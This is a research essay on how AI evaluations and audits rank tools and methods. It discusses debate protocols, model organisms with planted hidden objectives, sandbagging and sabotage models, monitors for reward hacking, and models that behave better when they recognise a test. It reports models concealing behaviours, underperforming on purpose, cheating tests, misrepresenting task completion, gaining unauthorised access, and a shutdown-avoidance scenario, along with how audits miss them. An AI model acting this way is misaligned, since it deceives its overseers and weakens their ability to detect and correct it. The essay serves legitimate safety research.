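| Code | Ability | Debate, open consultancy | Debate in one pairing of three |
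| Logic puzzles | Ability | Debate, open consultancy | Debate in both pairings |
| Science and technology, human judges | Expertise | Debate, consultancy | Debate |
| COVID-19 claims, human judges | Expertise | Debate, consultancy | Debate |

Debate wins most often, but many of its wins are over a consultant who must sometimes defend the wrong answer. Whether it beats direct answering, or a consultant who chooses which answer to defend, depends on the task and the models.

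### Which weakness does the protocol repair?

How often a protocol has won on past tasks is therefore a poor guide to how it will rank on a new one. Anyone who claims that debate's lead will carry over needs to explain which weakness of the judge debate corrects, and why the same correction would work on the new task. This is Pearl and Bareinboim's condition, that the mechanism behind a result must be the same in both settings, applied to judges.

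When a text is hidden from the judge, debate helps because debaters can quote the missing passages. If this explanation is right, debate should also help someone who has no time to read a long contract. The explanation gives no reason to expect debate to help a judge who has read a proof and can't follow it. The DeepMind results fit this explanation, since debate clearly beat direct answering when articles were hidden but had little or no advantage on closed-book questions.

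The explanation has to be different for code because the judge sees everything. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes a successful debate from the first Qwen pairing. The task was to construct a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The sum is smallest, at 2*n* − 1, when every other node is attached directly to the root, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and a trivial case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and gave the counterexample *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, for which the program tries to build a tree even though the sum can't be less than 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

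The judge tested the program only on cases that didn't challenge the proposer's reasoning. The critic fixed this by supplying a case that the judge hadn't tried but could check with the programming skill it already had.

The same explanation would have wrongly predicted success in a debate from the gpt-oss pairing. The proposer's formula had a similar weakness. It was right for every *n* from 1 upwards but wrong for *n* = 0, and the critic gave this even simpler counterexample. But the judge wrote, incorrectly, that the program treated zero as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection without checking it. The explanation therefore has to include what the judge does with a counterexample, as well as whether the critic supplies one.

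Explanations like this are easy to find after the results are in. Even if the critic's advantage over the judge had nothing to do with debate's success, the three pairings with the largest advantage would be the three successful ones one time in ten. Predicting the outcomes of new pairings before running them would be a much better test. If debate kept winning on enough different tasks, it would be reasonable to expect it to win on another task of the same sort, even without an explanation. But all the tasks in the table have known answers, and the target task may not.

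Elasky and colleagues recommend checking both conditions on the target before relying on debate. We can measure whether the critic is more accurate than the judge only on cases with known answers. The transcripts show whether the judge checks the critic's claims, even when nobody knows the right verdict. For a social science paper written by an AI agent, the judge may be able to check some objections but not others. A judge with the analysis logs can check a claim that the agent tried hundreds of subgroups and reported one by counting them, but may have no way to check a claim that a modelling assumption is unreasonable.

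## Do auditing tools that work on planted behaviours work on natural ones?

An auditor who examines a finished model for undesired behaviour doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Auditing tools range from programs that hold thousands of test conversations with the model to methods for reading its internal state, and developers have to choose among them. Researchers compare the tools on model organisms, which are models with faults the researchers planted themselves. Developers can rely on the comparison only if the tools that are best at finding planted behaviours are also best at finding behaviours that arise by accident.

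### How researchers plant a behaviour

Suppose a designer wants a model that steers people towards Italian food. There are three common ways to train it:

- With example conversations, the designer fine-tunes the model on chats in which someone asks for a dinner idea and the assistant suggests lasagne.
- With synthetic documents, the designer fine-tunes it on invented articles, advertisements or reports that describe or imply the preference.
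- With preference training, the designer uses pairs of answers and makes the lasagne answer more likely relative to the curry answer.

After such training, a model often admits to the behaviour when asked, which makes an audit too easy. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues therefore added a stage of training to discourage admissions. An automated questioner tried to extract admissions, and a language model rewrote the answers that revealed the behaviour. The researchers trained half of their models on the rewritten answers with ordinary fine-tuning and the other half with KTO, a method that also treats the original admissions as examples to avoid. The models trained with KTO admitted less than the others.

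### Anthropic's auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a planted objective. They trained a Claude model on documents about 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

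Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three teams with access to the model and its training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it. The successful teams all found the few training documents that describe the errors. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features with recognisable meanings, but Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler search of the training data could also have led to the objective.

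An objective that arose by accident would probably not come with documents that describe it explicitly, so the game may have been unrealistically easy for those three teams. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Marks and colleagues warn against drawing confident conclusions about which techniques work best. Anthropic later planted the same objective in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and found that simple methods based on the model's answers failed to uncover it.

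### Thirteen ways to equip an auditor

Human teams can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. AuditBench uses an AI agent instead, so researchers can test many tools on the same models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained one version on conversations and another on documents. They then trained each version in two different ways not to admit the behaviour, which produced 56 models.

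The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and another language model checked whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each target 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 11,648 audits.

Black-box tools use only the text a model produces, while white-box tools also use its internal activity. Three of the black-box tools avoid the ordinary chat format. In text completion, the target model continues raw text. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. Prefilling fixes the first words of its answer. In the assisted versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs and gives the auditor all the results.

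| Added to ordinary chat | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, assisted | 58.0% |
| User sampling, assisted | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

This ranking of tools averages over four types of test model, with 14 models of each type. Assisted text completion found 86.6% of the behaviours in document-trained models with ordinary training against admissions, and 82.6% in those with KTO. The tool's overall rate of 58.0% therefore implies an average of only about 31% on the conversation-trained models. A benchmark with fewer document-trained models would have shown a much smaller lead for assisted text completion.

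White-box tools do better than ordinary chat in some cases and worse in others. The table shows the difference between the average success rate of the five white-box tools and the success rate with chat alone.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against admissions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Ordinary | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Ordinary | less than 1 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
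| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

A developer who tested only on the easiest models would give the auditor white-box tools, which would make audits of more resistant models worse. Breeders would call this a crossover interaction between the tool and the type of test model. On conversation-trained models with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

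The best tool also depends on the behaviour. Petri, which runs its own test conversations, helped the auditor identify models that defer to users who are wrong. The auditor succeeded in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's results and in 17 with chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, the auditor did worse with Petri, succeeding in 37 of 64 audits with it and in 60 without it. A developer who doesn't know a model's fault can't know whether Petri will help find it.

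AuditBench also ranks ways of building the test models by how hard the resulting models are to audit. On average across the tools, auditors succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which type best represents the difficulty of auditing future models, and they recommend testing tools on many types.

### Why accurate tools did not always help

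While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used a quicker test that checked only whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't improve the audits. The researchers call this difference a tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

The auditor might not use a tool it is given. In two thirds of the audits that offered the unassisted text completion tool, the auditor never called it. The assisted version helped partly because it generated many inputs without relying on the auditor to think of them.

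A tool can also distract the auditor. Steering a model towards honesty means changing its internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor investigated those instead. With Petri's summaries, the auditor questioned the target only about a third as often as without them.

Finally, the auditor may see the right evidence but draw the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that handles only the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. For another model, Petri's summaries described an assistant that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor mistook this for flattery.

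This gap can reverse a ranking of tools. Suppose the crucial clue appears in tool A's output in 90% of audits and in tool B's output in 60%, but the auditor interprets it correctly 30% of the time with A and 70% of the time with B. Tool A scores higher on the quick test, but audits succeed 27% of the time with A and 42% with B. If a better auditor interpreted the clue correctly 95% of the time with either tool, audits would succeed 86% of the time with A and 57% with B. The ranking found with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, might therefore not hold for a more capable auditor or a human expert.

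### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

The types of model in AuditBench differ both in how they learned the planted behaviour and in how strongly they show it. If auditors do better on one type, the cause may be the training method, or its models may misbehave more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by planting the same behaviours in different ways and matching their strength.

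The researchers used two small open models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. They trained each group of models to show one of three harmless behaviours: treating false facts about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or repeatedly mentioning submarines in military contexts. For each behaviour, they compared seven training recipes. Six train a finished model further on conversations, documents or preference pairs, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. It repeats OLMo's original preference training with some of the examples changed to favour the behaviour, which was possible because OLMo's developers published all of its training data.

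The researchers measured how often each model showed the behaviour on prompts that should trigger it. They adjusted the training until the models with the same behaviour were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version, apart from some cake models that were slightly weaker. On unrelated prompts, the behaviour appeared in only 0.14% of answers on average. In total they trained 61 models and tested four white-box tools on them. All four use activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text:

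- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Activation steering amplifies the change that training made to the activations, so that hidden tendencies show up in the model's answers.
- The logit lens translates activations from the middle of the network directly into words.
- The Jacobian lens does the same after correcting for what the later layers would do to those activations.

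The order of the recipes from easiest to hardest to audit was largely inconsistent across behaviours and tools, and sometimes differed between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent result was that models made with integrated training were among the hardest to audit with activation oracles and steering. The logit lens was an exception for Italian food.

Chance differences between training runs probably don't explain the inconsistency. When the researchers retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, most results barely changed, though the researchers tried this for only one behaviour. Changing the source of the data had a larger effect. Submarine models trained on newly generated synthetic data were harder to audit than those trained on data from outside sources, even though both sets mentioned submarines equally often.

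### Distilled and diluted models

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learned the behaviour from conversations that a teacher model wrote. Most of the teachers were models the team had already trained. Each student started as a clean copy of the other base model, so an OLMo teacher had a Gemma student. The table shows how often auditors using activation oracles identified the behaviour.

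| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly | 41.1% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, so a weaker behaviour doesn't explain the fall. One explanation the researchers suggest is that the usual training data has an unnatural style that leaves traces in the network. A student wouldn't pick up those traces, because it learns the behaviour from its teacher's ordinary way of answering. If so, a tool that does well on standard model organisms may partly be detecting traces of that style, which a model with an accidental behaviour wouldn't have.

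Mixing in unrelated data is another way to make a planted behaviour less conspicuous, and Minder and colleagues had found that it did so reliably. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, however, Szablewski and colleagues found that it did not always make the test harder. It substantially lowered the oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

*The Model Organism Lottery* ranks recipes for building test models. It doesn't show which of the four tools is best, because their scores are on different scales, such as accuracy for the oracles and the total probability of relevant words for the logit lens. But it does give indirect evidence that how well a tool works depends on the combination of tool and recipe, since the recipes ranked differently under different tools. If some recipes simply made a behaviour easier to read, their order would be the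 same for every tool.

The tools could still rank in the same order across recipes. Suppose tool A finds 80% of the behaviours planted with one recipe and 60% of those planted with another, while tool B finds 30% and 40%. The first recipe's behaviours are easier for A to find and the second's are easier for B, but A is better on both. If A found 45% and 35% instead, the first recipe would still be easier for A, but B would be better on the second. Comparing the tools would require giving them to the same auditor and scoring them in the same way, as in AuditBench.

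The models in this study are also far smaller than those developers audit before release, and their behaviours are harmless. In 2025, another group built models that misbehave when told nobody is monitoring them, and tried two detection methods on them. The project's leader did not expect the results to transfer to the most advanced models, because he considered the test models too simple.

### What else the training changes

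Planting a behaviour may damage a model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports tests of several public collections of models with planted behaviours, including AuditBench. Most of the models had less consistent preferences than the models they were made from, and many were worse at following instructions, even when they still did well on a general knowledge test. A version of AuditBench's deferential model, based on Qwen 3 14B, used the format for written reasoning correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before the behaviour was planted.

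Some models also repeated their training data. The documents in AuditBench describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4, made by a company called Nexus. Document-trained Qwen models mentioned one of these names without being asked to in 15.2% of 18,584 texts. Arcadia Alignment examined 300 of these texts and judged that 41% had no connection to the prompt. About half of those also described the hidden behaviour as if it were an established fact.

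Together, these figures mean that about 3% of all the texts (0.152 × 0.41 × 0.5) revealed the behaviour for no reason. If every model did this at the same rate, an auditor who read 100 unrelated texts would have a 96% chance of finding at least one such passage. A model with an accidental fault has no invented documents to repeat.

The results are disputed. One of AuditBench's developers replied in the comments that the broken format was probably caused by training the Qwen models without written reasoning, and that their main results come from the Llama models. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak because, for instance, a model trained to speak in poetry should be expected to follow precise instructions less well.

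The leaks are harder to dismiss. Independent researchers reported in the same discussion that they had built a tool to find them. It has the model write many texts and picks out those to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a trusted reference model does. They say that an auditor with this tool found 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool tested so far, and nearly all of those in document-trained models. They warn that future deceptive models may not leak in this way. Leaks may also explain part of assisted text completion's lead in AuditBench, because this tool did especially well on document-trained models.

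### Criteria for a realistic test model

In October 2026, Wang, Bau and Wallace proposed checking a model organism before using it to test tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (2026) sets out three criteria:

- The model should show the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not when it is absent.
- It should keep its general abilities, measured by a test of knowledge and by the quality of its conversation.
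- Its written reasoning and its activations should look like those of the original model.

For example, to check the written reasoning, a language model reads solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses whether the altered or the original model wrote them. If the two models' solutions are indistinguishable, about half of the guesses will be right.

Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed planted behaviours more clearly in models that had kept more general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. So damage doesn't always make audits easier. Leaked documents help black-box tools, which read a model's text, but the logit lens seems to work less well on models that have lost abilities. A collection of damaged models could therefore favour black-box tools even if white-box tools, such as the logit lens, were better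 on an undamaged model.

The researchers also planted three biases in a model that answers medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and audited 163 versions. Here, the relationship between a version's abilities and what the Jacobian lens revealed depended on the bias. For the racial bias, the lens revealed more in versions with better medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For a bias about women and rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less in versions that were better at conversation (−0.40). A developer therefore can't correct a tool's score with a single formula based on how damaged the test model is.

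Their comparison of training methods favours preference pairs over ordinary fine-tuning. They advise against mixing in general conversations without a specific reason, because this made the written reasoning less natural in all six of their comparisons. They also recommend moving the finished model part of the way back towards the original:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Planting a behaviour changes a model's parameters, and this change can be partly reversed. In one model with an age bias, keeping 80% of the change left the bias about as frequent and made the model more like the original in other respects. When 60% or less was kept, the bias was no longer frequent enough.

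These criteria can help designers choose how to build test models, but meeting them doesn't prove that a model is realistic. Wang and colleagues note that they found only correlations, and that designers could optimise for the measurements without making models more realistic. A natural fault may also come with other changes, so a test model that differs from the original only in the planted fault could be unrealistic.

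### Audits that can accuse an innocent model

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the auditor isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses out of ten. A developer's audit can also raise false alarms about harmless models, which may change which tool is better. Suppose tool A flags 90% of models that sabotage their developer and 40% of harmless ones, while tool B flags 70% and 5%. A scores higher on a benchmark with only saboteurs. But if 20 of 200 models are saboteurs, A flags 18 of them and 72 harmless models, so 20% of its alarms are correct. B flags 14 saboteurs and 9 harmless models, so 61% of its alarms are correct.

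*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to tell harmless models from ones that sandbag, meaning they hide an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. To mislead the auditors, it also gave three harmless models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 hours of work, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and accused all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they classified two correctly.

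Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked genuine. Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, did better, but the models' odd habits triggered false alarms. Training each model on a single correct answer was the most effective method and restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the sandbagging models.

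The sandbagging game compares tools, and its result differs from that of AuditBench, where black-box tools led. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which uses AI agents to investigate the model from Anthropic's 2025 game, interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to success. The three tests used different auditors and offered different tools, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the planted behaviours. But a developer choosing the leading tool would have picked a different one in each test. The sandbagging game also had only one team of auditors, and Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may respond to retraining more easily than models that sandbag for other reasons.

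### A test of a developer's real audit

Researchers can also use model organisms to test a developer's existing audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic. They used records of real tasks to train three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, and added two harmless versions. They didn't train the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Petri then produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, with the same settings as a pre-release audit, and a researcher who normally works on those audits examined the results.

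The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated audit alone exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It found clear examples of sabotage by the other two and almost always flagged them in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. The study therefore ranks an audit with a human above one without, at least for these models.

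Even this ranking depends on how the researchers built the test models. The two harmless versions misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated audit would have reached the correct final classification without the human if the comparison had been with the released Sonnet 4.5.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

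The main argument for model organisms is that their faults are known. Otherwise, an auditor who finds nothing can't tell whether the model is sound or the tool doesn't work. Anthropic used its automated auditing agent on released models from two developers, including OpenAI's o3, and found concerning behaviour by every model in simulated situations, though nothing it considered egregious. This shows that the agent can find faults that nobody planted. But there is no complete list of these models' faults, so the share that the agent missed is unknown.

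Anthropic's risk report of April 2026 describes a test of the system that monitors its training runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of a varied set of realistic hacks often enough to raise a serious alarm. However, the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview, which arose in normal training, was discovered when employees used the model for complex work, not in the company's evaluations. Anthropic responded by training against several problems, including gaining unauthorised access and destructive workarounds.

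The two results are compatible. The test with known hacks measured whether the monitor detects cheating that happens during training. Anthropic thinks the later behaviour came mainly from training generalising badly, which it wouldn't expect to see directly in the training records. The monitor could therefore do well on the test and still give little warning of what happened in use. Planting more hacks of the same sort would have made the 90% figure more precise without revealing this limitation.

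Researchers can compare tools on a model without knowing all of its faults. Suppose they use two tools on the same model with the same effort, and people confirm 12 of the faults found with tool A and 8 of those found with tool B. Tool A has found one and a half times as many, whether the model has 20 faults or 200. The unknown total cancels out of the ratio, just as a shared difference in difficulty does. But this comparison counts all faults equally, so tool A would still score higher if tool B had found the only dangerous one.

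A developer could also turn a case like Mythos Preview into a test with a natural fault and a known answer. After employees discover a fault in an early version of a model, the developer can give that version to auditors who haven't heard about the fault and compare how often they find it with each tool. A collection of such cases would still contain too many faults that are easy to notice, because somebody has to notice a fault before it can be included.

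## What changes when the model can tell it is being tested?

An audit can also miss a fault because the model recognises the test and behaves differently. If some training methods work mainly when the model thinks it is being tested, tests can rank them above methods that work better when it doesn't.

### How recognition reverses a ranking

Suppose a developer compares two methods for reducing misbehaviour. A model trained with method A misbehaves 5% of the time, whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A model trained with method B misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks so and 15% of the time when it doesn't. If *r* is the share of cases in which the model thinks it is in a test, B's overall percentage is

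2r + 15(1 − r) = 15 − 13r

| Setting | Recognition | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 90% | 5% | 3.3% |
| More realistic test | 80% | 5% | 4.6% |
| Still more realistic test | 70% | 5% | 5.9% |
| Real use | 10% | 5% | 13.7% |

The ranking of A and B flips at a recognition rate of r = 10/13, or about 77%. A developer who relied on the original test would choose B, with a selection regret of 8.7 percentage points. Making the test slightly more realistic wouldn't correct this choice, because B still scores better at 80% recognition. One warning sign is that B's rate rises by 1.3 points between the first two tests while A's doesn't change. If recognition is the only thing that differs between the tests, extending that trend to 10% recognition gives the correct figure of 13.7% for B.

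If model A misbehaves less than model B both when they recognise a test and when they don't, and both recognise tests equally often, then A misbehaves less overall, whatever that shared rate is. But training can also change how often a model recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and training raises its recognition rate from 40% to 95%. Its measured misbehaviour falls from 12.4% to about 2%, even though its behaviour in each condition hasn't changed. If it suspects a test 5% of the time in real use, it still misbehaves about 19% of the time there.

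OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training two models to reason about a set of rules against scheming before they act. Covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models' better recognition of tests may have affected these results.

### How often models recognise tests

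The simplest way to measure whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. The paper treats these scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked.

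The ranking of models by how well they spot tests could change with a different set of transcripts, because the real transcripts came from several AI models and every judge rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural.

Researchers can also get a lower bound by counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, since it may notice a test without writing about it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) used both measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and found bounds that were far apart. When asked, the model identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, seemed to explain most of its judgements. But the model mentioned being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of cases when reasoning through alignment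 tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. So *r* could be almost anything for these tests, although it was far higher in tests than in real use by both measures.

More recent figures are also hard to interpret. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, the company found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped one of its choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Forkast reports a fall on a different measure. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer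 model may notice fewer tests or just write about them less. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Researchers can study how recognition changes behaviour by telling the model that it is being tested. The LessWrong user peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a sentence to a task's prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 in both conditions, but the added sentence could change how it ranks against other models. A hypothetical model that cheated 20% of the time in both conditions would cheat less than Fable 5.2 without the sentence and more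 than Fable 5.2 with it. Peralice tried the sentence in only one environment and calls the results very tentative.

The effect can also depend on the behaviour. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment by Ray, Srivastava and colleagues on ten older models. Each model had to follow a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. Models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, and the increase ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. About a quarter of the variation depended on the particular pairing of model and value. A developer therefore can't measure the effect for one behaviour and subtract it from a model's other scores.

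### What the model thinks the test is for

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six OpenAI models in a test of whether coding agents respect warnings and in similar situations in real use. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas researchers usually worry that models behave better in tests. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. These figures are from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

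The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input, it succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially and naming a wrong one lowered it.

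A ranking of models can reflect how well they guess a test's purpose. Suppose two models both respect warnings 61% of the time when they guess the purpose correctly and 23% when they don't. If one guesses correctly in 80% of cases and the other in 40%, they score 53% and 38%. The 15-point gap doesn't show how they would behave in real use, where there is no test purpose to guess.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored higher on the test still tended to do better in real use. However, the comparison covered only six models, and the test cases only approximately matched real ones.

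### Making an audit look real

If recognition causes the problem, one remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried this with Petri in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. Petri's auditor normally invents everything the tested model sees, including the supposed developer's instructions, the tools and the code. The researchers gave the auditor a library of real instructions, tools and code to copy or adapt.

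A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real coding session, and picked the more realistic one. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picked the audit. The rate would be 50% if audits were indistinguishable from real sessions.

In the audits, a user asked a coding agent to fix a bug without changing the tests, which included one that no honest fix could pass. Across 50 audits in each condition, the real materials raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The judge's criticisms were much less often that the audits looked too clean, but slightly more often that tool results were inconsistent, probably because the more complicated environments were harder for the auditor to track.

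The tested model, also Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic audits. This is some evidence against a large effect on this model, but it doesn't show that recognition is harmless. The judge still identified the audit in about two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain the situation is real. When they repeated the audits with an older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly, but the margin of error was large.

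A study of this size could also miss a change big enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model trained with method B recognised audits as often as the judge did, and its recognition fell from 95% to 67%. Its misbehaviour would rise from 2.7% to 6.3%, which would drop it from ahead of method A to behind it. But in 50 audits, that is a rise from about one case to three, which could easily be chance. The study also tested finished models, so it can't show how realism affects the ranking of training methods.

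Sometimes the situation itself reveals that it is a test. In another scenario, an agent learned that a newer model was about to replace it and had a chance to prevent the shutdown. Even with real materials, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the new version raised it only to 19.3%.

Real conversations can look like tests for the same reason. The judge rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions. So the recognition rate in real use varies by situation, and may be highest in the most alarming ones. A model trained with method B would then behave best in those situations and worst in ordinary work. The opposite is also possible, because a model that thinks a situation is simulated may conclude that its actions have no consequences.

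### Tests built from real conversations

Researchers can start with a real conversation instead of trying to make an invented one look real. They cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the model being tested write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misbehaviour.

Outside researchers usually can't see users' private conversations with a company's models, so Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) tested whether public conversations could be used instead. They took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose contributors received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to have their conversations published. Five OpenAI models wrote new replies, and the researchers compared the rates of 19 kinds of undesired behaviour in those replies with the rates in OpenAI's private data.

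The predictions were rough but informative. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, for behaviours whose rates varied by a factor of 10,000. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models on each behaviour, once with WildChat and once with private data, and the average Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.57. In a related analysis, Williams and colleagues found that predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two GPT-5 models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

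WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours connected with agents' work, such as misrepresenting whether a task is finished, than for other behaviours. Two thirds of the WildChat conversations in the study have at most two user messages, so they rarely resemble a long technical task. Records of agents' work could help fill this gap. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public dataset, and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them.

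Sheahan and Carroll then compared WildChat with Petri. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge found anything wrong. For the 11 models with published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. This is surprising because Petri's conversations are synthetic and designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as handling uncertainty badly. If so, the agreement is weak evidence about rarer and more dangerous behaviour. The models also come from different companies and years, which makes them easier to rank. The comparison includes no private data that could show whether either ranking holds in real use.

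### Predictions from private data

OpenAI can use its own recent conversations, which resemble future use more closely. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models. For behaviours whose real rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, their method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. On the subset where they could compare it with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts, their method was right 92% of the time, while predictions from the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Predicting a rise or fall means ranking two models, so this is direct evidence that rankings can transfer to real use.

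The method was less impressive for behaviours that hardly changed. For GPT-5.4, it was no better than predicting that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2.

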